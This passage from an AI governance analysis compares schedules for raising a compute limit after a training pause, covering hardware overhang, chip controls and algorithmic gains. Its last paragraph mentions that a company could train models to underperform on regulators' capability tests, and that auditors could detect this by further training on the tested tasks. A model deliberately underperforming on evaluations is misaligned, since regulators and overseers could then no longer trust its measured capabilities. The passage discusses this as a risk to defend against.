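| × 4.5 | Never | × 2.0 a year |
| × 9.5 | 6 years | × 2.8 a year |
| × 20 | 3 years | × 3.9 a year |
| No limit | First full-size run | × 7.7 at once |

If the limit rises as fast as hardware, developers stay three years behind indefinitely. If it rises twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, they catch up in three years. In both cases, researchers can test models of intermediate size before anyone trains a much larger one, and engineers get the practice they missed during the pause.

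Raising the limit in steps gives little protection if the rule collapses partway, because the hardware remains available throughout. Halfway through the three-year schedule, developers could still train a model with 9.5 times as much compute as the limit allowed. Restricting chip production protects against this by leaving less surplus compute. The two measures would also work together. If chip sales stayed level during the pause and the largest possible training run grew only tenfold, a limit that rose 20-fold a year would use up the surplus much sooner.

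Steps measured in FLOP also don't account for improvements in algorithms. If methods became nine times as efficient during a pause, even a training run at the old limit would have nine times as much effective compute as before. Plan A avoids this by raising a ceiling on measured capability, which reflects gains in both hardware and software. Regulators would then depend on their tests, and a company could train its models to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and checking whether their scores jumped.
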